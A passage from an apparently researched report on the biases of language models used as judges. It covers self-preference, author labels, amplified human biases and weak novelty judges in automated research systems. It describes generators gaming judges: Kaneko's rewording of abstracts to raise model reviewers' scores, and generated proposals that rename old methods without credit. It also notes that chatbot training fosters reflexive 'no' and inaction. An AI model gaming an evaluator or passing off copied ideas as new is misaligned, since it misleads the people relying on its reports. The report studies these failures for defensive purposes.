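Chae and colleagues removed the models' writing style altogether. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, such as events and settings, and repeated this 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Because people had fixed the wording in advance of the test, a judge could recognise only a model's choices, although these were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers estimated self-preference, β, from

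score = baseline + β × (own selection) + judge effect + author effect + selection effect.

In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 above, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 below. Most of this reflected quality, as nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. β was 0.18 with all ten judges, and 0.003 without two that gave almost everything the same few scores. Individual models could still favor their own selections even with an average near zero, and a further analysis found that β varied considerably between judges.

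These results are compatible with the medical ones if self-preference depends mainly on how a model writes and less on what it includes. The two experiments also differed in subject and method, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Telling a judge who made something can itself change the score. Chae and colleagues matched selections for quality and described each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by about 0.4 points on average, whoever had made the selection. In the medical test, however, self-preference fell by about 8% when model identities were revealed. The results may differ because Chae and colleagues told the judge outright that the work was its own.

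### A generator and judge from the same family

A judge's preference for output from its own model family should matter less in OMNI-EPIC, whose generator and judge come from different families. The AI Scientist is more exposed because its model scores its own ideas. The model can identify these ideas as its own without a label, and the labelling experiment suggests that this could raise their scores.

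If one model generates every candidate, an equal self-preference bonus won't change their ranking, though it will let more of them past a fixed threshold. Self-preference would change the ranking if the judge favoured the most characteristic examples of its family's style. It would also do so if items from several models competed, and the judge's own family could then gradually fill the archive even if its ideas were no better. These are inferences too, because the experiments measured single rounds of judging answers, captions and story elements, not an archive of tasks.

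### Machine-written and human-written stories

A judge may also favour machine-written text from model families other than its own. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 human-written stories from a Reddit forum with 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and Llama 3.3 70B rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who wrote them. None of the stories came from a Llama model, so this was not self-preference in the strict sense.

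The 115 human participants saw little difference between the human-written and machine-written stories, and rated the machine-written ones significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. Llama rated the machine-written stories higher on all 11 qualities. For novelty, people gave the human stories an average of 3.03 and the machine stories 3.18, while Llama gave them 4.20 and 4.90. Llama also gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 for originality and for overall creativity, so those scores could not have been used to select the best ones.

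The study has some weaknesses. Llama 3.3 was the only judge, and it dates from 2024. The two sets of stories were written from different prompts. Most participants (91%) were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in English and in Italian translations made by models. Anyone who read a human-written story in translation was reading a model's prose, so the translation may have hidden differences that Llama detected. Each story also received only about two human ratings.

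Llama gave higher novelty and originality ratings to more predictable text, as measured by how well a language model could guess each next word. That would be a serious fault in a judge of interestingness, but part of the pattern could be another case of Simpson's paradox if machine-written stories are both more predictable and rated higher by Llama. Predictable text still tended to score higher among the human-written stories alone, but among the machine-written ones the relationship was very weak and reversed.

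*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether later training makes a model prefer predictable writing, using two families of small open models at successive stages of training. Each judge compared pairs of stories from the other family, which ruled out self-preference. Later training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. If these judges prefer predictable writing, they probably acquired most of that preference before the later training.

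## Measuring whether models exaggerate or soften human biases

Most experiments on position, length and self-preference bias did not include human judges, so they can show that a model is biased but not that it is more biased than the people it replaces. Studies in which people and models judged the same items have found that models amplify some human biases, probably weaken others, and sometimes show the opposite bias. However, some of the most striking figures depend heavily on how the researchers summarised the ratings.

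### How averaging raises a correlation

Suppose a person's rating of a text is the sum of three independent parts:

rating = quality + shared bias + personal noise.

The shared bias might be that everyone likes longer text to the same degree. Suppose the variance (a measure of spread) is 1 for quality, 0.1 for the shared bias and 1 for personal noise. The bias then accounts for 0.1/2.1, or 4.8%, of the variance in one person's ratings. Averaging the ratings of a very large crowd cancels out the noise and raises that share to 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. The correlation between length and rating rises from 0.22 to 0.30, although an extra hundred words still adds the same number of points.

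A model that had learned the crowd's average perfectly would also show a correlation of 0.30. It would look more biased than individual people, but only because its judgments lack their noise.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), people and three model judges rated how verbose the answers of 25 language models were. Across the 25 models, average ratings correlated with word counts at 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people. Contreras treats this as an example of verbosity bias, but length is fair evidence of how verbose a text is, so a judge can follow it closely without overrating long answers.

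The human averages were also much noisier. They came from 300 answers, with a median of 37 ratings per model, while the judges rated all 2,500 answers. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human averages, meaning how well two independent sets of them would correlate, at 0.31. The standard correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability, raises the human correlation from 0.44 to 0.79 and removes most of the gap. The same correction reverses the result for disclaimers. Verbosity ratings correlated with the number of disclaimers at 0.41 for people and 0.48 for the judges, but the corrected human figure is 0.74. With 25 models and such noisy ratings, neither comparison is good evidence that the judges amplify or dilute human biases.

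Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how much a rating changes when they add a feature to an otherwise unchanged text. Averaging doesn't inflate that change, but researchers can compare it between people and models only if both use the rating scale in the same way.

### How a majority verdict sharpens a preference

Asking a model judge to choose between two texts avoids the problem of different rating scales but can exaggerate a small human bias. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good texts 55% of the time, and the model always picks the text that most people would choose. It will pick the longer text 100% of the time, even though it has no preference for length beyond matching the majority.

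This still counts as amplification, and it would matter in an open-ended search. If a different person chose each time, the shorter text would be kept in 45% of cases, but the majority judge would never keep it.

A judge that always picks the majority's choice can sharpen a preference only when people disagree about the same pair. If 55 out of every 100 people prefer the longer text in each pair, this judge always chooses the longer text. If everyone agrees about each pair and the longer text wins in 55% of pairs, the judge also chooses it 55% of the time, which matches the human rate. People often disagree about which item in a pair is more interesting, as they did in the photograph study, so a consistent judge can sharpen a slight preference considerably.

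Reward models are especially prone to this effect because of how researchers read their scores. Developers train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer one to the other. A model that had perfectly learned a 55% preference for longer answers would score the longer answer about 0.2 higher, since ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. But Bharadwaj and colleagues counted only which answer scored higher, so they would measure this model's skew as 100%.

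Their results for lists may be an example of amplification. In the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. On pairs edited to differ in formatting, the models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time. The two figures come from different items, so comparing them does not directly measure amplification. People also liked the lists in the edited pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

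Majority voting can also exaggerate the bias in a human benchmark. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three votes on each edited pair. If each voter independently had a 55% chance of choosing the longer text, a panel of three would choose it 57.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 84% of the time. The same model judge could therefore seem to exaggerate human bias when compared with individuals and soften it when compared with a large panel.

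### Labels that name the author

The clearest amplification of a human bias comes from an experiment on how author labels affect people's and models' judgments of a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in many different styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

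| Share choosing GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every condition, so the difference between the last two rows measures the effect of the labels. The labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3.

The original labels were a little unfair, since one named a famous author and the other just said "AI-generated". But the models showed a similar bias when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI label said "award-winning AI". In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

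Part of the gap could still come from sharpening. A label changes choices more often when the chooser is otherwise consistent, so a model with the same prejudice as people but less randomness would also show a larger shift. Choice shares can't distinguish this from a stronger prejudice. In either case, the label would change far more of a model's selections than a person's.

This result is compatible with the finding by Chae and colleagues that judges give higher scores to work labelled as their own, because the alternative label in that study was "another language model", not a human author. A judge could rank work labelled as human first, its own second and another model's third. In a search where a model writes everything, labelling every item as AI-written would probably lower all the scores together. AI labels would do more damage in an archive that mixed human and machine work, because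 they could decide which items survived. These last two points are inferences, because Haverals and Martin tested style matching.

### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared this bias in people and models in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). Their first experiment gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

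The models also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share in the same way. As a result, the models could give opposite advice when the question was reversed. With everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, people's answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, summarise the same research as a 45% shift in models and 5% in people. The 5% fits the Reddit result, but the 45% is well above the largest gap there. It may come from a different experiment or measure, so the range for the individual models is safer to use.

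*OMIT the Action* (2026) points out a weakness in the omission-bias measurement: it relies on 13 paired scenarios and only a few model families.

The apparent preference for "no" may also come partly from the wording and order of the options. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position in the list of options all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately for ten newer models and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. In several of the newest models, reversing the question seemed to make almost no difference, even though the models had a real bias toward one verdict.

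These experiments did not involve interestingness, but OMNI-EPIC's second judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge were biased towards "no", it would reject too many tasks when asked whether they are interesting and accept too many when asked whether they are boring. Its developers could check for this bias by asking both questions about the same tasks.

### Where people lean further, or the other way

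Model judges do not always respond to a feature more than people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six model judges with human ratings on two sets of answers, one of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. They modelled a judge's underlying score as

judge score = β × human preference + γ × feature.

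γ is negative when the judge rewards a feature less than people do and positive when it rewards the feature more. For length, γ was negative for every judge on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also rewarded creative and engaging answers less than people did (−0.32 to −1.27) and bold text more (0.25 to 0.77).

The creativity result is the most relevant to a judge of interestingness. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's users often want to be entertained, while nobody had told the model judges to value creativity. OMNI-EPIC's prompt does mention creativity, which might reduce the difference.

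These estimates have two limitations. First, a negative γ could mean either that the judge rewards length less than people do (dilution) or that it penalizes length (reversal). Second, a noisy judge could produce a negative γ without any bias against length. If its scores miss part of what people like, and people like longer answers, then length will help predict human votes even after the model accounts for the judge's score. This would appear in the formula as the judge undervaluing length. The result for bold text is harder to explain this way, and it fits Soumik's finding that most judges overvalue markdown.

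Maia Polo and colleagues used unedited answers, and they caution that their results are associations. For example, a longer answer on Chatbot Arena may also contain more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs and got a different result. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the signs are opposite, meaning that on average people slightly disfavoured these features while the model favoured them. Random noise can shrink a correlation, but it doesn't systematically reverse its sign, so this looks like a real reversal.

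The two studies may be compatible. People could like long answers that contain more and dislike padded ones, while models are worse at telling the two apart. Soumik's judges did recognise when an answer had lost substance, so they must be able to make the distinction at least partly. Testing this explanation would require people and models to judge both padded answers and answers with real additions.

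Some comparisons show that humans and models share a bias, but not which group has more of it. For example, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that fake references and rich formatting influence human judges as well as models.

### Stories rated by experts, lay readers and models

Whether a judge amplifies or reverses a bias can also depend on which people it is compared with. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected very short stories from 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience acted as experts. They, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 each rated all 431 usable stories for creativity on a five-point scale. Ninety-six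 lay readers rated 273 of them. None of the human raters knew which stories came from models.

The researchers then fitted a formula to each group's ratings. Its weights measure how strongly each feature of a story predicted the ratings when the other features were held constant.

| | Experts | Lay readers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for human stories | 3.58 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Average for machine stories | 2.33 | 3.65 | 4.26 |
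| Weight on number of unique words | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Weight on difference from other stories | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |

Lay readers rated the machine stories 1.19 points higher than the human ones, and the models rated them 1.85 points higher. Experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher. The models therefore amplified the lay readers' preference and reversed the experts'. Averaging out noise can't widen a gap measured in points, but the missing stories and different uses of the scale could have contributed to the models' larger gap.

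The weights are harder to compare because the lay readers agreed much less with one another than the models did. Ismayilzada and colleagues used the median of five lay ratings for each story. The readers' reliability ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across the questions, compared with at least 0.86 for the models' ratings of the stories' qualities. Correcting for the readers' lower reliability would raise the lay weight on unique words to between 0.44 and 0.56, at least as high as the models'. On this evidence, the models preserved the lay readers' taste for elaborate vocabulary without amplifying it.

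The last row of the table is more worrying for open-ended search. Lay readers gave lower ratings to stories that differed more from others written with the same three words, and models showed this preference more strongly. After the same correction, the lay weight would be between −0.38 and −0.49, still weaker than the models'. A judge with this preference would reject the variety the search is supposed to produce.

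However, machine stories were more alike than human ones and used more unique words. They often shared stock phrases, such as "in the heart of the", which appeared 33 times. The formula did not include who wrote each story, so a judge that rated machine stories higher for some other reason would also seem to favor long, typical ones. As with Tutone and colleagues' stories, researchers would need to repeat the analysis within each group.

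Models were also the worst at identifying the author, with 71% accuracy compared with 81% for lay readers and 94% for experts. This may help to explain why models favour machine stories here but penalise text labelled as AI-generated in the experiment by Haverals and Martin, since a prejudice against AI writing has little effect when the judge doesn't realise that a machine wrote the text.

### Preference training as a cause

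Training can sharpen a bias, as can the final verdict. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favour familiar-sounding text even among equally correct answers. If raters choose the more typical of two equally useful answers 55% of the time, a reward model that learns this accurately will score that answer 0.2 higher. Standard preference training then multiplies the odds of producing it by e^(0.2/β), where β again sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the model writes the more typical answer 88% of the time.

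This calculation concerns a model's writing. A model might apply the same sharpened preference when judging, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign of this in the small models it tested. Typicality bias is therefore a well-supported explanation for uniform writing but only a possible one for biased judging.

The moral dilemmas provide more direct evidence that later training can affect verdicts. Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no". The raw pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Centaur was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning in itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The more likely cause is training towards what the company and its users considered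 good chatbot behaviour.

This result comes from one model family, and a raw model may answer so erratically that a bias is hard to detect. It also differs from the experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, in which patterns of bias depended mostly on pretraining. Different biases may enter at different stages. A preference for "no" could come from training a chatbot to be cautious, while anchoring on a number could come from its pretraining text.

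### Biases not yet measured for interestingness

None of these studies gave people and models matched items that differed in one suspect feature and asked which was more interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked about interest but tested only its link with difficulty, and the pairs in the photograph study were not matched. The evidence for the human biases that are most likely to matter is therefore uneven:

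- Negativity, vividness and surprise: none of the studies measured how strongly people and models respond to these features on the same items.
- Apparent depth: Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon on people and models, but asked which answer was better. None of the studies gave models the explanations with irrelevant neuroscience that impressed lay readers.
- Familiarity: the story ratings suggest that models penalise unusual stories more than lay readers do, but the raters were judging creativity, and the result may partly reflect who wrote the stories.
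- Length: there are several comparisons, which disagree about whether models respond more or less than people. They concern verbosity, creativity or the quality of an answer.

Negativity would be the easiest of these to test. Researchers could show a model two headlines that Upworthy tested for the same story, ask which is more interesting, and compare how much each negative word affects the model's choices and readers' clicks. They would need to account for sharpening, because a model that always picked the headline more likely to win would turn an advantage of a few clicks per 10,000 views into a win every time.

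## Tests of whether model judges can tell new substance from new wording

Systems that generate research ideas usually use a judge to assess whether an idea is new compared with earlier work, which is a narrower question than whether it is interesting. Novelty is also easier to check, because someone can search for the earlier work. But a language model can give an old idea a new name in seconds, and a judge that bases its decision on the name will keep the idea.

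### An old method under a new name

A machine-generated proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" uses a "resonance graph" to measure how unsure a language model is of its answer. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) traced the proposal to a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The method in that paper collects several answers to the same question, measures how similar each pair is, and records the results in a table called a weighted adjacency matrix. If the answers differ widely, the model is probably unsure. The resonance graph is the same table under another name, and the other steps match too. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match.

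The proposal uses an unfamiliar term, describes a coherent method and does not mention the 2023 paper, so a judge given only the proposal has no evidence in the text that the method is old. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that such a judge can score an idea higher when its prior work is hidden and lower when that work is cited. People can make the same mistake. The experts who had already reviewed this proposal in a study by Si and colleagues did not notice the overlap.

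To expose the copy, someone would have to restate the proposal in standard terms, find a paper that does the same thing, and compare the two step by step. Gupta and Pruthi tested how well models can find and compare papers by having GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When a model received both the disguised proposal and its source, it recognised the copy 89% of the time. When it had to find the source with an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 68.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.3%. From memory alone, GPT-4o succeeded 32.7% of the time and Claude 1.3%, though GPT-4o probably had an advantage because it had written the disguises. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals it received.

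Finding the source was therefore harder than recognising it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may search better. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often the models would mistake an original proposal for a copy.

To find out how common such copying is, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 generated research documents, assume plagiarism, and look for the sources. In 24% of the documents, the experts found a method that was copied or largely borrowed without credit, and the source papers' authors agreed. Including cases in which those authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. The documents included ten showcase papers from The AI Scientist, three of which were confirmed cases. Most of the other documents came from a system that searches the literature for similar papers and discards any proposal that matches one, but this check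 removes only about 1% of proposals.

The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the similarity score by at least two points on the five-point scale, although the 24% figure accounts for this. The experts also had limited time and could have missed other sources. More seriously, nobody examined human-written proposals in the same way, so the study doesn't show that models borrow more than people do. Its results are still evidence that a judge can't assume a generated idea is new because it looks new.

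### Stronger claims for the same research

A writer can also describe the same research as more original. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of about 99,000 journal articles for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first time" and "a novel approach". ChatGPT had scored the articles from their titles and abstracts. Those with at least one of these phrases scored 0.07 to 0.13 points higher for originality on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality but only 0.002 for rigour.

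This is only a correlation, and articles that claim to be new may really be more novel. Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence, and Kousha and Thelwall summarise several from 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions so that the novelty claims sounded more assertive or more cautious. Five model reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher and the cautious versions lower, though the size of the effect varied by reviewer. Kaneko paraphrased only the abstracts of 640 papers, trying to preserve their meaning and using model reviewers' scores as feedback. Scores for the full papers rose.

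Kaneko's procedure resembles an open-ended search in which only the prose varies. It also shows that a generator can exploit a judge without inventing false results. When people write honestly, a confident claim of novelty carries some information, because the author has usually read the literature and risks embarrassment. The same claim carries much less information when it comes from a model that hasn't searched the literature. These experiments used papers from machine learning and related fields. Showing that models amplify a human bias would also require human ratings of the same rewritten papers.

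### Six judges and two sets of pairs

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest controlled test of novelty judges. They took ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages.

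The researchers labelled 154 ideas as novel. In each case, most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it, the conference had accepted the paper, and the paper's ratings were in the top tenth for its area. They labelled another 145 ideas, which met the opposite conditions, as less novel. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 154 ideas, with only the name of a research area as input, no access to the literature, and one attempt at each idea. They assumed each generated idea would be less novel than the reviewed idea it was paired with.

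Three Claude models and three GPT models, all with training data that ended before the submission deadline, then judged the ideas. They read abstracts without experimental results, since a generated idea has none. Each judge compared the two ideas in a pair three times in each order. The idea it chose more often won, and a tie counted as a failure.

When both ideas were human, the judges chose the right one 74% to 84% of the time. When one was human and one was generated, their accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet tied on 35% of these mixed pairs and chose the generated idea on about 25%, so its low accuracy came more from ties than from preferring generated ideas.

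These figures depend on the assumption that the generated ideas were less novel. To check it, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, where the assumption seemed most doubtful, including 25 on which Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had failed. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. He or she called one of them, "Spectrum Learning", a generic combination of standard techniques. It treats the amount of human labelling in a dataset as a continuous spectrum and adjusts the training method accordingly. One expert's judgement can't establish what the whole field would think.

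Another problem with the human pairs is that the novel papers were also better in general. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) found that reviewers' novelty scores at the same conference in 2022 and 2023 were hard to separate from quality. One model-based system, RAG-Novelty, correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. The correlation barely changed when the researchers replaced the system's summary of related work with one for an unrelated paper, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. The system was apparently judging whether the abstract sounded like a good paper. The judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* could have done the same with the human pairs.

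### One sentence in the prompt

The same study found that a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on the prompt. In one prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that reviewers for a top conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On the pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time with the first prompt and 40.9% with the second. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs, and at least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, whether or not the study's labels are correct.

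The first prompt may have worked so well because its mention of reviewers led the judge to look for the idea that resembled a real conference paper. Only one idea in each generated pair had ever been reviewed. The results for the human pairs, where both ideas had been reviewed, fit this explanation. Compared with the researchers' standard prompt, mentioning reviewers changed accuracy on the human pairs by at most 1.3 points when ties counted as half right. On the generated pairs, it raised accuracy by 7 to 23 points, and Opus 4.6 reached 100%. If this explanation is correct, the prompt would help little in an open-ended system, where a model usually writes every candidate.

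Another change to the prompt is more relevant to such systems. The standard prompt included a warning that combining common methods does not normally count as novel. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed it, every judge's accuracy on the generated pairs fell by 5 to 13 points, counting ties as half right, while accuracy on the human pairs barely changed. This suggests that many generated ideas combine familiar parts, and that judges tend to credit the combination unless the prompt discourages it. The researchers also removed two other instructions at the same time, including one against favouring new methods over new analyses or datasets, so removing the warning may not explain the whole effect.

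The effect was less consistent when the judges scored one idea at a time. Without the warning, three judges did better on the set that included generated ideas, two did worse and one barely changed. The same edit can help a judge that is too strict and hurt one that is lenient, so developers can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model will work with its replacement.

The choice of prompt can also decide which idea generator appears better. Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus's ideas won 38% of comparisons under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers. Nobody knows which set of ideas was more novel, and a researcher using only one of the prompts could have reported either model as the better one.

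### The same ideas as plain plans

If judges were mainly reacting to polished prose, removing the polish should make them more accurate. Sternlicht and colleagues tested this by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to turn every abstract into a short plan in plain language, with one part for the purpose and one for the mechanism, without adding information.

For judges that scored ideas one at a time, the researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1. The F1 score for novel ideas reflects what share of them the judge finds and how often it is right when it calls an idea novel. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for ideas that are not novel, and 100 is perfect. With the plans, the scores of four of the six judges changed by less than 4 points on each set of ideas. GPT-5.2 lost 6.3 points on each set, and GPT-5.4 lost 8.2 on the set with generated ideas.

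In the pairwise test, the largest change was a loss of 11.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the generated pairs. A rise in its share of ties, from 35% to 48%, accounts for the whole loss. It chose the wrong idea about as often as before.

Presentation therefore affects some judges, but it does not explain most of their errors. No judge improved much when the ideas were in plain form. The judges also remained sensitive to the prompt. With the plans, GPT-5.4's accuracy on generated pairs fell to 22% when the prompt simply asked which idea was novel, which was lower than with the abstracts.

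The test is limited because a plan can keep the original abstract's invented terms. The plan for the resonance proposal, for example, could still have contained a resonance graph. Rewriting removes sales language, but exposing a renamed method also requires replacing each invented term with a description of what it does. A useful follow-up would be to take methods known to be old, describe each once in standard terms and once in invented ones, and measure how much a judge's score changes.

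### Giving the judge earlier papers

Showing judges earlier work has had mixed results. Sternlicht and colleagues gave each judge the abstracts of five related papers for every idea. This raised some judges' accuracy by up to 16 points and made no clear difference to others. For ideas from some of the other idea generators, it significantly reduced accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the papers and wrong with them. The errors went in both directions. One novel idea combined two known measures of distance between probability distributions. Without the papers, GPT-5.4 recognised that both measures were known but considered the combination new, as the reviewers had. After reading one paper on each measure, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination.

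In another case, a generated idea proposed learning about taste and smell from their connections with images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 called this a broad combination of known components when it judged the idea without the five papers. Given the papers, it noted that none of them covered the entire idea and concluded that the idea was novel.

A judge can find a precedent for almost anything if it compares an idea part by part, but it will rarely find one if it looks for a single paper that covers the whole idea. The prompt's instruction to assess novelty "in relation to the provided related work" probably made both errors more likely, because it implied that the five papers were the whole literature. GPT-5.4's overall score hardly changed, so the papers must have corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

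A more thorough search did not solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run unlimited web searches. It cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and its macro-F1 on the set with generated ideas was 78, 11 points lower.

They also tested two tools built to check novelty. One is the literature search that The AI Scientist uses to screen its ideas. The other is Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves papers, ranks them and compares the idea with the top ten. The table shows their macro-F1 scores beside those of the ordinary prompt that used less reasoning and no search.

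| Judge | Human ideas, Opus 4.6 | Human ideas, GPT-5.4 | With generated ideas, Opus 4.6 | With generated ideas, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ordinary prompt | 73.9 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 76.6 |
| The AI Scientist's checker | 65.2 | 48.1 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56.0 | 52.1 | 64.2 | 52.6 |

With Opus 4.6, running The AI Scientist's checker on the set with generated ideas cost about $82, compared with less than $3 for the ordinary prompt. With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's checker rejected most of the novel ideas, while Idea Novelty Checker accepted most of the ideas that weren't novel.

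The comparison is somewhat unfair to these tools. The ordinary prompt asked whether an idea was original enough for a top conference, which is close to how the researchers had labelled the ideas, but the tools used their own instructions. If nobody has published an idea, a tool that checks for overlap with earlier papers could reasonably classify it as new, even if it is too minor for a conference.

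Liu and Zhai avoided this difficulty with a test that any novelty checker should pass. They recorded the checker's novelty score for a paper, added a copy of the paper to the earlier literature the checker could search, and checked whether the score fell. The AI Scientist's checker passed for 70% of exact copies and 73% of paraphrases. When they spread the paper's claims word for word across several earlier papers, it passed 50% of the time, no better than chance. They ran this checker with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might do better.

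OpenNovelty, a system that compares a paper's contributions with earlier work and cites its evidence, did much better on the same kinds of copies. In two research areas, it identified every exact copy, 96% to 100% of paraphrases, and 76% to 78% of cases in which the claims were scattered. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. This is good evidence that a model can recognize old ideas in new wording when it has the right papers and a structured way to compare them.

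Real overlaps are harder to detect. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. They tested three systems on these cases, though not OpenNovelty. A system that measures the distance to the nearest earlier paper passed in only 25% of cases, because the paper the reviewer named was seldom the nearest, and its median rank was eighth. A judge given only the three nearest neighbours, like the one that screens new families of language-model tests, could easily miss such an overlap. OMNI-EPIC's judge gets ten, which would have included the named paper slightly more than half the time. Tasks differ from papers, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

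Checking claims can also change a judge's verdict on human work. In a small test in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a judge compared the original researchers' next version of an idea with a quick rewrite by a model that had no search tools. Reading only the text, the judge rated the researchers' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3, with 4 ties. When it checked each novelty claim against earlier papers, the result was 13 to 9, again with 4 ties. With only 26 pairs, the second result is compatible with no difference. Part of the researchers' original lead seems to have come from claims that the search did not support, so wording can make people's ideas look more novel too.

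### Reasons like a reviewer's, scores near the middle

Some systems ask for a novelty score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark for testing such scores. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and includes only submissions whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty. Each idea has a score from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' ratings, and comes with an average of about 25 related papers. Schopf and Färber found that models gave reasons similar to the reviewers' but often gave a different score.

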